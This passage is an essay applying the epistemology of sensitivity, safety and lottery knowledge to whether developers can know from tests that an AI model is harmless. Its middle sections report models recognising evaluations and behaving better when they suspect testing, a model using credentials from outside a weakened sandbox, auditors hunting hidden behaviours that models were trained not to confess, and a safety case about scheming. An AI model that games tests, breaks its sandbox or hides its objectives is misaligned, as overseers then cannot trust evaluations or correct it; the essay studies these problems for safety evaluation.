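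Some engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one could still work when another failed. If two versions each fail once in 30,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together only about once in a billion hours. But Butler and Finelli identified independence as the key assumption, and no feasible amount of testing can confirm that it holds at such low failure rates. A developer who adds a second AI model to check the email assistant has the same problem, since both models may fail on the same unusual task.

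AI developers can run tests faster than aircraft engineers can, because a test of the email assistant might take a minute and thousands can run at once. Kaur nevertheless uses 100,000 independent tests as a ceiling on what is feasible, which may be too low for a developer with short tasks and automatic scoring. Running the tests is easier than finding millions of realistic, independent tasks and scoring the results reliably, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tasks. For harms too rare to detect with 100,000 tests, Kaur advises developers to look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

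These figures apply to a tester who samples tasks at random and waits for a failure. A skilled attacker who searches for the circumstances in which a model fails may need far fewer attempts. In an illustration by Kaur that uses invented numbers, a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If one such campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Random testing would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to match that when the choice is between failure rates of one in a thousand and one in two thousand. If the campaign succeeded against 85 per cent of acceptable models instead of 10, finding nothing would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Developers therefore need to know both success rates to interpret a campaign that finds nothing. They can estimate the rate against dangerous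 models by trying the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models for comparison, but that almost none of them report how often their attacks succeed. Kaur thinks the rate against acceptable models is even harder to estimate.

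## The sensitivity condition: would the tests have caught a dangerous model?

Passing the tests means little if a dangerous model would have passed them too. Some epistemologists base a requirement for knowledge on the same idea. Under the sensitivity condition, which Robert Nozick set out in 1981, you know a claim only if you would not have believed it by the same method had it been false.

### Anna on Friday and on Sunday

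To apply the condition, we imagine what philosophers call the closest possible world in which the claim is false, where everything else is as similar as possible to ours. Suppose ticket 54 had been the winning ticket. The odds would still have been one in a million, and on Friday Anna would have done the same sum and believed that she would lose, so her Friday belief fails the condition. Her Sunday belief meets it, because the newspaper would have printed ticket 54's number and she would not have believed that she had lost. Newspapers do misprint numbers, but a world in which ticket 54 wins and the newspaper also misprints the result differs from ours in one more respect, so it is not the closest.

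The condition thus separates the two beliefs without using their probabilities. It also implies that longer odds would not help Anna, which fits the survey by Ebert and colleagues, where the size of the lottery hardly changed how many people said that Harry knew.

The condition includes the words "by the same method" because of one of Nozick's examples. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits her. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was well, to spare her feelings, and she would believe them. She still knows that he is well, because she would not have got the false belief by looking at him.

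*Solving the Lottery Problem* (Zhao 2026) describes two ways to include the method in the sensitivity condition. In the simple version, we look at the closest worlds in which the claim is false and check whether the person believes it there by the method she actually used. In Nozick's version, we consider only worlds in which the claim is false and she still uses that method. The two versions can give different results when she would have stopped using the method if the claim were false.

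### Sensitivity and likelihood ratios

Sensitivity resembles the likelihood ratio that Kaur uses to measure test results. Both distinguish Anna's belief based on the odds from her belief based on the newspaper. The odds are the same whether ticket 54 wins or loses, so their likelihood ratio is 1. If the newspaper misprints the winning number once in 10,000 draws, it is about 10,000 times as likely to report that another ticket won if Anna lost as if she won.

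But the likelihood ratio depends on how probable a pass is if the model is dangerous and how probable it is if the model is harmless, while the sensitivity condition concerns only the first case. A badly designed test might fail 99 per cent of dangerous models and 99 per cent of harmless ones. A developer who believes a model is harmless only when it passes this test would very probably not have believed it if the model had been dangerous. Yet the pass is no evidence that the model is harmless, because both kinds of model are equally likely to pass.

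The likelihood ratio also takes in every way a model might be dangerous, weighted by its probability, whereas sensitivity depends only on the closest possible case in which the model is dangerous. Suppose a set of tests catches nine in ten dangerous models and never fails a harmless one. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of ten in favour of harmlessness. But the developer's belief that the model is harmless is still insensitive if a small change in its training would have produced the kind of danger that the tests miss.

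### The chute, the vending machine and the cautious player

Ernest Sosa gave the best-known objection to the condition. A man drops a bag of rubbish down the chute from high up in a block of flats and, a minute later, believes it is in the basement. We would normally say he knows this. But if the bag had snagged on the way down, he would still believe it had arrived, so his belief is insensitive. Many beliefs about things we set going and then leave are insensitive in the same way.

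A defender of the sensitivity condition can argue that if the bag were not in the basement, perhaps that would be because the man had forgotten to drop it, and then he would not believe it was there. We can avoid this objection by changing the claim to "the bag I dropped has arrived". The defender could instead deny that the man knows the bag has arrived, and say he knows only that it very probably has. That would treat the chute like a lottery, and we would also have to give up much of our ordinary knowledge of things we haven't observed. Explanationists, who look at why the man believes what he does, treat the chute differently from a lottery. If Sosa is right, a developer whose belief is insensitive may still know that a model is harmless, if her grounds are as good as the man's.

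Zhao's first case instead involves a sensitive belief that does not seem to be knowledge. Kattie buys a ticket from a vending machine that pays winners at once, while losers have to wait for an announcement. None of the players know this. Kattie gets her ticket and no money, reflects on the long odds, and correctly believes that she has lost. She seems to know this no better than Anna did on Friday. But if she had won, the machine would have paid out and she would not have believed that she had lost, so her belief is sensitive by the simple version of the condition.

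Something similar could happen to a developer. Suppose that another team, unknown to her, monitors every training run and would have withdrawn a dangerous model before it reached her. She would then never have believed that a dangerous model was harmless, however poor her own tests were. Nozick's version deals with both cases. We must imagine that Kattie wins but still relies on the odds, perhaps because the machine has jammed, and so believes that she has lost. We must also imagine that the dangerous model reaches the developer's tests.

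Nozick's version seems to give the wrong answer for another of Zhao's players, Cindy. She holds one ticket out of 100,000 and believes, because of the odds, that she is unlikely to win. This belief is more cautious than Anna's, and it seems plain that Cindy knows it to be true. But suppose she were likely to win, perhaps because somebody had rigged the draw in her favour without telling her. If she relied on the same odds, she would still believe that she was unlikely to win. Her belief is therefore insensitive, and by Nozick's version it is not knowledge. Zhao borrows a term from Steven Luper-Foy and calls Cindy's method one-sided, because it can lead her to believe the claim but never to reject it.

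One reply is that a person's evidence includes only true propositions. If somebody had rigged the draw, it would be false that Cindy's chance was one in 100,000, so she could not have had that evidence, and there is no world in which she has it and is wrong. Zhao answers with a version in which Cindy counts 1,000 tickets herself, misses one, and concludes that each has a one in 999 chance. She still seems to know that she would be unlikely to win, though her premise is false. Her best remaining evidence is that her chance seems to be one in 999, and it could seem that way in a rigged lottery too. This answer is less secure than the original case, because a defender of the reply can say that Cindy's knowledge rests on her true evidence that there are roughly a thousand tickets.

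### What counts as the same method

Another way to defend the claim that Cindy knows is to describe her method more broadly, as the use of statistical evidence in general. The closest world in which she is likely to win may then be one in which she has bought a great many tickets. Her statistics would be different there, and she would not believe that she was unlikely to win, so her belief is sensitive. Zhao objects with the case of a player who knows nothing about the odds but has lost the same lottery a few times, and concludes from this that she is unlikely to win. Under the broad description she uses Cindy's method and her belief is also sensitive, but she doesn't know. Zhao concludes that a narrow description wrongly implies that Cindy doesn't know, while a broad one wrongly implies that this player does.

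Developers face the same choice about how to describe their method. If the method is "testing the model before release", a developer with careless tests gets credit for everyone else's careful ones. If it is "inferring harmlessness from 10,000 passes", the passes are part of the description, so the method is as one-sided as Cindy's, and every belief that a model is harmless would be insensitive, however good the tests. The natural description lies between these. It includes the tests the developer chose and her rule for interpreting the results, but not the results themselves. Testers can write down the tests and the rule before they begin. Lottery players have no such plan, so Zhao's dilemma is harder for Cindy to escape than for the developer.

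But this description doesn't make every test two-sided. If a dangerous model would pass whatever the tester did, the procedure leads to the same belief in either case, just as Cindy's sum does.

### The cost in closure

Anna's belief that she will be unable to afford a safari is sensitive. If she could afford one, that would most likely be because she had a better-paid job or larger savings, and she would know about those. Her belief that ticket 54 will lose is insensitive, although it follows from the safari belief. So anyone who accepts the sensitivity condition and thinks Anna knows that she will be unable to afford a safari has to reject even single-premise closure.

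Suppose that if the email assistant had been dangerous, it would have been clumsy and failed many of the tests. Then the developer's belief that it is not dangerous is sensitive, because she would not have held that belief if it were false. If the assistant is not dangerous, it follows that it is not a dangerous model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. But if it were such a model, it would have passed, and she would have believed exactly what she believes now. The sensitivity condition therefore has the strange consequence that she may know the assistant is not dangerous without knowing that it isn't a dangerous model that recognises tests.

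Nozick and Dretske would accept this failure of closure, but most people would find it an odd thing for a developer to tell a regulator. One might try to restore closure by adding that people know whatever they competently deduce from what they know, even if the deduced belief is not sensitive. But Anna could then know that her ticket will lose by deducing it from what she knows about the safari, and the sensitivity condition was introduced to rule that out. It is safer to use the condition as a good question to ask about the tests than as part of a definition of knowledge.

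### Two dangerous assistants

Whether the absence claim about the email assistant is sensitive depends on what the assistant would have been like if it were dangerous. That depends on how the developer built it, which the tests may not reveal.

Suppose first that a dangerous version would have forwarded confidential documents on at least one task in a thousand, perhaps because its training had taught it to copy outside contacts into its replies. It would almost certainly have failed at least one of the 10,000 tests, and the developer would not have believed it harmless. A strict reader may object that "almost certainly" isn't enough. A random sample can miss every failure without anything going wrong, whereas something has to go wrong for a newspaper to misprint a number, so some of the closest worlds contain a dangerous model with a clean record. On the strict reading, no random sample can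 make a belief sensitive. It seems more sensible to require only that the developer would very probably not have believed the claim if it were false.

Suppose that a dangerous version would do harm only in conditions that never occur in the stock of tasks, or would behave well on anything it recognised as a test. It would then have passed all 10,000 tests, so the developer's belief fails the sensitivity condition on either reading.

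More tests of the same kind would help catch only the clumsy assistant. Its chance of a clean record, (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> for a failure rate *p* and *n* tests, shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If a dangerous model never fails under test conditions, *p* is zero and its chance of a clean record is 1, however many tests it takes.

A model may also recognise only some of the tests. Suppose a model fails once in a thousand tasks in real use, recognises 99 per cent of tests, and behaves well on all of those. Its failure rate in testing is one in 100,000, so it has a 90 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests. The developer would need about 300,000 tests to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, compared with 3,000 for a model that recognised none. Even this assumes that the model recognises each test independently, but tests from the same source are likely to share the features that identify them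 as tests.

A forum essay, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), argues that relying on tests of a model's inclinations requires some reason, from outside the tests, to believe that the model isn't gaming them. According to the essay, tests of capability are more trustworthy because developers can first train the model on the dangerous task and then measure how well it does. A model would find it hard to hold back an ability during training that directly rewards it. But training a model to do something does not show whether it would have done it unprompted, so training first does little to support the absence claim about the email assistant.

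### How often models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a record came from a test. Each score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model in the study scored highest.

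The models got these scores when they were asked directly. Li and colleagues regard the scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The researchers also had to collect their real cases from public sources, and those cases may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Developers' own reports suggest that models often notice tests without being asked about them. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness in its Claude Mythos 5 model as "significant, and not always verbalized". According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, scored at least 6 out of 10 on the company's awareness scale, against 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32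 per cent for Claude Opus 5. A score of 6 means that readings from inside the model connect its awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. cheema complains that Anthropic does not estimate how far, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where most tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Anthropic may have made its models much safer, but better recognition of tests could produce the same fall, and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude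 models. Anthropic says this suspicion makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. Besides tests like this one, the company relies on monitoring during training, outside testers and studies of the model's internal workings.

A small experiment suggests that a model may behave differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, in an environment that tempts a model to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt included a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice calls these results very tentative, since they took a couple of days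 and come from one environment.

In an OpenAI study, models behaved worse in a test than in real use, even though they often recognised the test. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar situations from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models said they thought they were being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and in 5 to 24 per cent of real ones, yet all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their behaviour seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed its purpose respected the warning 61 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those that thought it was checking their resistance to malicious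 instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly.

A developer therefore can't correct a test result just by knowing how often the model recognised the test. If recognition makes a model look worse, a dangerous model is more likely to fail, so the developer has, if anything, better reason to believe that a model that passes is not dangerous. If recognition makes a model look better, as in peralice's environment, a dangerous model may pass.

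### Planting a flaw to see whether auditors find it

Researchers can also check whether an audit would catch a dangerous model by building a model with a known flaw and handing it to auditors. In an early trial by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams of human researchers found the model's hidden objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *AuditBench*, with an AI system as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and trained the models not to admit to them. The auditor knew that there was something to find and could make ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

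The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded in 58 per cent with the best tool, in which a second AI system wrote varied texts for the model to continue. So even under favourable conditions, the auditor missed the hidden behaviour in at least two runs out of five.

Some behaviours were much harder to find than others, which limits how much repeating the audit would help. Using chat alone, the auditor found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. If every behaviour had the same 35.5 per cent chance of being found in each run, five runs would miss only about one behaviour in nine. But extra runs add little for the easy behaviours and would add nothing for a behaviour that the auditor had no way of bringing out. Detection also depended on how the researchers had planted the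 flaw. The best tool found more than 80 per cent of behaviours in models that had learned them from documents describing the behaviour, but it gave little advantage with models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the trial gives no false-positive rate. A likelihood ratio needs that rate, but the sensitivity condition doesn't. An audit that finds 58 per cent of planted flaws may also find a larger or smaller share of the flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training.

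Real incidents provide a rougher check. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The company evidently learned something from the incidents that it had not learned from its earlier assessments.

### A safety case under review

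Google DeepMind has published one of the most explicit attempts to argue from tests that a model is not dangerous. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that tests show Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

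In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report spending about four person-months examining that safety case. For each claim, they asked whether the test results would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. They judged that the evidence moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. They reached the same two verdicts about situational awareness.

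The scores would have shown if a model had done well on DeepMind's tasks, but a model that could be stealthy in use, with better tools or a longer record of earlier work to draw on, might have scored as badly as the one tested. DeepMind had also not shown that the model was trying its best. The reviewers deliberately looked for faults to offset the bias of a developer assessing its own product. They couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

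They also disputed the first step of the argument. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over 460 million dollars. Both failures required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, without any stealth. A model in the same position could do severe harm without any of the abilities DeepMind tested for, and its low scores would look exactly like those of a harmless model.

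## The safety condition: could the belief easily have been false?

A belief can fail the sensitivity condition and still be in little danger of being false. Bags don't easily snag in a good rubbish chute, and many epistemologists think this is why Sosa's man knows his bag has reached the basement. They defend the safety condition, which says that you know a claim only if your belief in it could not easily have been false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, its foremost defenders are Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa. "Safety" here describes a belief, not an AI system.

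Philosophers state the condition more exactly in terms of close worlds, which are possible worlds that differ from ours only in small ways. Someone knows p by a certain method only if p is true in every close world in which she still believes p by that method. Remote worlds don't matter here, whereas the sensitivity condition made us consider the nearest world in which the claim is false, however remote it was.

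Anna's Friday belief fails the safety condition, because in a world almost exactly like ours ticket 54 wins and she still does her sum on Friday and believes that it will lose. Her Sunday belief passes, provided that the newspaper could not easily have printed the wrong number. Unlike under the sensitivity condition, the father at the zoo can know both that the animal is a zebra and that it is not a disguised mule, because he could not easily have been wrong about either, and closure holds.

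In the close world where ticket 54 wins, Anna believes on Friday that she will not be able to afford a safari, and she is wrong. So the safety condition implies that she doesn't know that her ticket will lose or, less comfortably, that she can't afford a safari. A colleague with the same salary and no ticket may know that he can't afford one. Closure holds here too, but only because buying a cheap ticket is enough to make Anna lose knowledge she had about her finances.

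### Related questions

The condition as stated has a loophole. Suppose a broken calculator displays random numbers and happens to show 156 for 12 × 13. Someone who trusts it plainly doesn't know that 12 × 13 is 156, but her belief meets the condition, because arithmetic is the same in every possible world and so she could not have believed this falsely.

Many defenders therefore adopt a global version of the condition, which requires that the method that produced the belief could not easily have produced a false belief on a related question. The calculator could easily have shown 157, so the belief fails this version. The original, local version concerns only the claim itself. How strict the global version is depends on what counts as related. Hirvelä, whose proposal Zhao reports, counts every proposition in the same inquiry. Ochoa Echeverria considers a still wider version, which also includes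 false beliefs that other people could easily have formed in the same way.

### A few balls and a misprint

Both versions depend on which worlds are close, and closeness can't be the same as probability. If the more probable error were always in the closer world, Anna's Sunday belief would be less safe than her Friday belief, since a misprint may well be more likely than a win.

Pritchard measures closeness by how much would have to be different. A losing ticket would win, he writes in a passage that Zhao quotes, if "a few coloured balls fall in a slightly different configuration". He contrasts this with a misprint in a reliable newspaper, where somebody has to make a mistake and the people who check the results have to miss it. The misprint is therefore further away than the win, even though it is more probable.

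One can object that a misprint takes only one slip of a finger, which is as small a change as a lottery ball falling differently. The contrast between the newspaper and the lottery does seem to depend on proofreading. If nobody read the proofs, one slip would put the wrong number on the page, and Anna would arguably learn less from the paper.

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio's *Knowledge and Objective Chance* uses the example of the dropped marble to give a more general reason to keep closeness apart from chance. If every outcome with a chance above zero happens in some close world, then the marble, which has a minute chance of tunnelling through the floor, does so in some close world. In that world the person who dropped it still believes that it will land on the floor, so her belief fails the safety condition. Almost every claim about the future has some chance of being false, so people would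 know almost nothing about the future. Defenders of the condition must therefore say that some outcomes are not close, even though they have a real chance of happening.

It is then hard to say why Anna's winning is a close possibility but the marble's tunnelling is not. The size of the chance can't be the reason, because in the survey by Ebert and colleagues much longer odds hardly changed people's verdict on Harry. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio admit that it is very hard to explain why we can't know lottery propositions when so much of our supposed knowledge runs similar risks. *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* (2020) similarly argues that a safety condition strict enough to exclude lottery beliefs tends to exclude obvious cases of inductive knowledge as well, and that Pritchard's answer to this problem fails.

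Part of the trouble may be that "close" has more than one meaning. Dutant (2010), in *Two Notions Of Safety*, distinguishes counterfactual closeness, which depends on what could in fact have happened in the specific circumstances, from what he calls normalized closeness. He says that epistemologists have typically assumed the counterfactual kind, and that a puzzle of Hawthorne's suggests they need both. Smith, in *Between Probability and Certainty*, goes further and defines a condition on justified belief in terms of normal worlds instead of close ones.

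### Lotteries with a twist

Several philosophers have tried to show that the ease of winning doesn't explain why ticket holders don't know they will lose. They invent a lottery in which the holder could not easily have won. If she still doesn't know that she will lose, then something else must explain the lack of knowledge in ordinary lotteries too.

Broncano-Berrocal's version involves twin sisters. Lisa buys a ticket for Lottie and leaves it in a drawer. Lottie hears about it and concludes from the odds that she won't win. The ticket had the winning number, but weeks ago the household help dropped it and the dog ate it, so Lottie won't win. If we add that the dog was bound to eat the ticket, her belief is true in every close world, yet she does not know that she won't win. This defeats the local version of the condition. Zhao defends the global version by arguing that the same reasoning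 could easily have led Lottie to believe, falsely, that the numbers on the ticket Lisa bought were not the winning numbers, and that this belief belongs to the same inquiry.

In Paterson's version the draw has taken place, and a woman who hasn't heard the result correctly concludes from the odds that her ticket has lost. The lottery's owners want to keep the prize, so they have set up a device that stops anyone who checks a winning ticket from believing that she has won. Paterson argues that the woman's belief meets even the global condition, though she doesn't know that she has lost. Zhao replies that the device affects only people who check the results, and this woman used a different method, reasoning from the odds. In some close worlds she uses that method while holding the winning ticket and falsely believes that it has lost. This reply seems right, so the case doesn't refute the condition.

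Zhao's own case is harder to answer. Jimmy buys one of 100,000 tickets in a lottery that advertises a single winner, and he believes, because of the odds, that he won't win. But the company has run out of money and has secretly decided to announce that an unsold ticket won, so that it doesn't have to pay anyone. For Jimmy to win, the company's finances would have to recover, its managers would have to change their minds, and his number would have to come up. No world like that is close, so Jimmy could not easily have been wrong. Yet he doesn't seem to know any better than Anna that he will lose.

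A defender of the global version can point out that Jimmy already has a false belief, since he thinks his chance of winning is one in 100,000. Zhao replies that Jimmy starts from this belief, so it is part of his method and not a result of it. The defender may do better to argue that Jimmy could easily have bought a ticket in an honest lottery and reasoned in the same way. Zhao considers this argument when discussing a version of the condition that uses normal worlds, and adds a detail to block it. Jimmy thinks lotteries are foolish, has never played one, and bought this ticket only to stop a friend who works for the company from nagging him. If he had not played this lottery, he would not have played any.

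The remaining defence is that the safety condition is only one requirement for knowledge, and Jimmy fails another. This is consistent, and Zhao's case leaves open that all knowledge must meet the condition. But the defence weakens the condition's explanation of the ordinary lottery. Jimmy and Anna hold the same belief on the same kind of grounds, so it would be odd if she failed to know because she could easily have won, while he failed for some unrelated reason. A person can lack knowledge for two reasons at once, but whatever requirement Jimmy fails, Anna presumably fails too, and that would explain her case without the safety condition.

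Ochoa Echeverria reaches a similar result with an Intergalactic Lottery. Each of an enormous number of planets spends nearly five thousand years choosing one digit of the winning number. One method is to wait for fungus on platforms of 16,000 square kilometres to grow into the shape of a numeral. A ticket that differs from the winner in every digit could have won only if all these processes had gone differently. She infers that either lottery beliefs are not true by luck, or that kind of luck is not a failure of safety. The fungus may not be so hard to divert, since a few spores landing elsewhere at the start might change the numeral. Jimmy's case makes the same point without raising that doubt.

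Other philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety at all. Bogardus and Marxen (2013), in *Yes, Safety is in Danger*, defend a counterexample against Broncano-Berrocal, who then defended the condition. *Saving safety from counterexamples* answers both sorts of objection with a version of the condition tied to the believer's method. Blome-Tillmann (2020), in *Non-Reductive Safety*, instead holds that we can't define the relevant similarity between worlds without relying on the notion of knowledge. On his view a counterexample is harder to construct, because nobody can show that a world is remote before deciding whether the person knows. 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions*, which summarises Hawthorne's criticisms of Williamson, notes that a theory of this sort may describe the structure of knowledge but is no longer open to a straightforward test. Such a theory would also be of little use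 to a developer who wants to find out whether she knows that a model is harmless, since she would have to settle that question before applying it.

### What could easily have gone differently for the email assistant

Suppose again that the assistant fails on one task in a million. The next-output claim could still easily have been false, because a harmful response may require only that another task comes up or a few words come out differently, just as Anna would win if only a few balls fell differently. So the employee doesn't know that the next response will be harmless, even if it is. A lower failure rate would not help as long as a failure remained possible on every use. The employee might know if the assistant could forward a document only through some freak sequence of word choices comparable to the marble's tunnelling.

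The deployment claim is at least as vulnerable, since a failure on any use would make it false. Over a year the firm will also reword the assistant's instructions and connect it to new tools, and small changes like these can matter a great deal, as GPT-4 Turbo's results with better supporting software showed. The absence claim, by contrast, already covers every prompt and tool, so if it is true, no change of prompt can make it false.

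If the assistant has no dangerous disposition, it has none whichever 10,000 tasks the developer happens to draw, so a different draw could have changed whether she believed the absence claim but not whether it was true. This is a weakness of the local condition, because a developer who ran only ten tests would meet it equally well. The global version is more demanding because it also covers related questions. Ten tests could easily have led her to a false belief about one of these, such as whether the assistant ever copies outsiders into its replies.

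Training is over by the time the developer forms her belief, but the close worlds must still include some with a slightly different past. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio point out that the condition would otherwise be trivial for every belief about the past and present. If close worlds had to share our whole history up to now, any true belief about that history would be true in all of them. In the assistant's case, the close worlds include some in which training began from different random weights or presented the examples in a different order.

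If one of these small differences would have produced an assistant that forwards documents, a dangerous assistant is a close possibility. But the developer would have a false belief in that case only if the assistant also passed her tests. The safety condition therefore depends on both the training and the tests, while the sensitivity condition depends only on whether the nearest dangerous assistant would have passed the tests. The table compares the two conditions for a true absence claim, using the local version of the safety condition.

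| Could training easily have produced a dangerous assistant? | Would the tests have caught it? | Sensitivity condition | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | met | met |
| No | No | not met | met |
| Yes | Yes | met | met, if we ignore lucky draws of test tasks |
| Yes | No | not met | not met |

The third row needs the qualification about lucky draws because a random set of tests can miss a dangerous assistant even when the tests are run properly. If we allow two small changes at once, a different training run and a lucky set of tasks, then the developer is mistaken in some close world. On a strict reading of the safety condition, she would then not know that the assistant is not dangerous, however many random tests she ran, unless the training was very unlikely to go wrong or something other than random testing would have exposed the danger.

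The second row repeats Jimmy's case. If training could not easily have produced a dangerous assistant, the developer's belief is safe even though her tests would have missed one, as tests may when a model recognises them. But someone who had run no tests and simply assumed that the assistant was harmless would have an equally safe belief. The developer's reasons lack a connection to the facts about training that make her belief safe.

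A developer could study those facts directly by repeating the training with different random starts and testing each result. If none of ten copies shows any sign of the tendency, she has some reason to think that the outcome was stable. But by the calculation used for the tests, the tendency could still appear in about one run in four. Repeating the whole of training is expensive for a large model, though repeating only its last stages should cost less. Even then, she must decide how large a difference in data or method still counts as small, and the safety condition doesn't specify a threshold.

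### A hundred premises at 99 per cent

So far the developer has relied on one body of evidence for one claim, but a full argument that a model is not dangerous has many premises. Suppose the case for the email assistant has 100, including that the log records every message sent, that the checking program reads attachments, and that the firm's stock of tasks includes the legal department's work. Each is 99 per cent probable, they are independent, and together they entail that the assistant is not dangerous. The chance that all 100 are true is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent.

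Many philosophers would conclude that the developer can't know the conjunction. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, disagrees. He holds that competent deduction from many known premises does extend knowledge, and that in extreme cases people know truths that are objectively improbable. His reason is that safety depends on close worlds and not on probabilities. In the developer's case the argument runs as follows:

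1. She knows each of the 100 premises.
2. By the safety condition, she believes none of them falsely in any close world.
3. So in every close world in which she believes all 100 premises, all 100 are true.
4. So if she competently deduces their conjunction, she could not easily have believed it falsely.

Small probabilities of error add up as premises are combined, but on this picture the conjunction stays safe. If none of the premises is false in any nearby world, neither is their conjunction, however many premises there are. Given multi-premise closure, which Williamson wants to keep, she therefore knows the conjunction.

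Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio challenge this with the principle that whatever has a high chance of happening happens in some close world. The principle is natural to accept, since it is hard to deny that a washing machine with a high chance of breaking down could easily break down. Suppose a great many people have each just dropped a marble, and each believes that their own marble will land on the floor. With enough people, it is highly probable that at least one marble will tunnel through the floor. By the principle, one does so in a close world, and whoever dropped it has a false belief there. So not all of these people know where their marbles will land. Since they all have the same evidence, it would be arbitrary to say that some know and others don't. But if none of them knows, then whether one person knows depends on how many strangers are dropping marbles. The argument doesn't use closure,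 because nobody has to believe that every marble will land on the floor.

In *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, Williamson accepts that such cases are easy to construct and notes that they raise problems for all but the most extreme theories of knowledge. To keep both his own view and everyday knowledge, he has to reject the principle and allow that an event with a very high chance of happening may happen in no close world.

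Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio describe two other responses. One is to require only that a belief be true in most close worlds. The developer may then know each premise without knowing the conjunction. But this also suggests that Anna knows her ticket will lose, and it creates a problem for even the simplest practical reasoning. A developer might know that the assistant passed its review and that she should release it if it passed, yet not know that she should release it. The other response is to fix the close worlds separately for each belief, so that the worlds relevant to a premise about the log need not be those relevant to the conjunction. This too would probably mean giving up multi-premise closure, though Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio take the option seriously.

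Unlike the premises about the marbles, the developer's premises mostly concern settled matters, such as what the logging program does, and the objective chance of a settled matter is 1 or 0. Her 99 per cent measures the strength of her evidence rather than an objective chance, so the principle about high chance doesn't apply directly. But the puzzle returns if each part of the system had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong when it was built, just as it returns for marbles dropped out of sight a minute ago.

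Even if steps 1 to 4 are all sound, the developer gains little, because she must already know all 100 premises. Nobody knows a falsehood, so the probability that she knows them all is at most the probability that they are all true, which is 37 per cent. On average, one premise in such an argument is false. A probability of 99 per cent also doesn't show that she knows any particular premise. If her only reason for believing that the checking program reads attachments is that 99 in 100 such programs do, she believes a lottery proposition, and by the safety condition she doesn't know it. If she has read the program's code and tried it on sample messages, perhaps she does know it.

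The probability that the assistant is harmless may be much higher than 37 per cent, since the assistant could be harmless even if a premise is false. The 37 per cent figure also depends on the premises being independent. If they tend to be true or false together, the conjunction could be as probable as 99 per cent. If they are independent, each would need a probability of about 99.99 per cent for the conjunction to reach 99 per cent.

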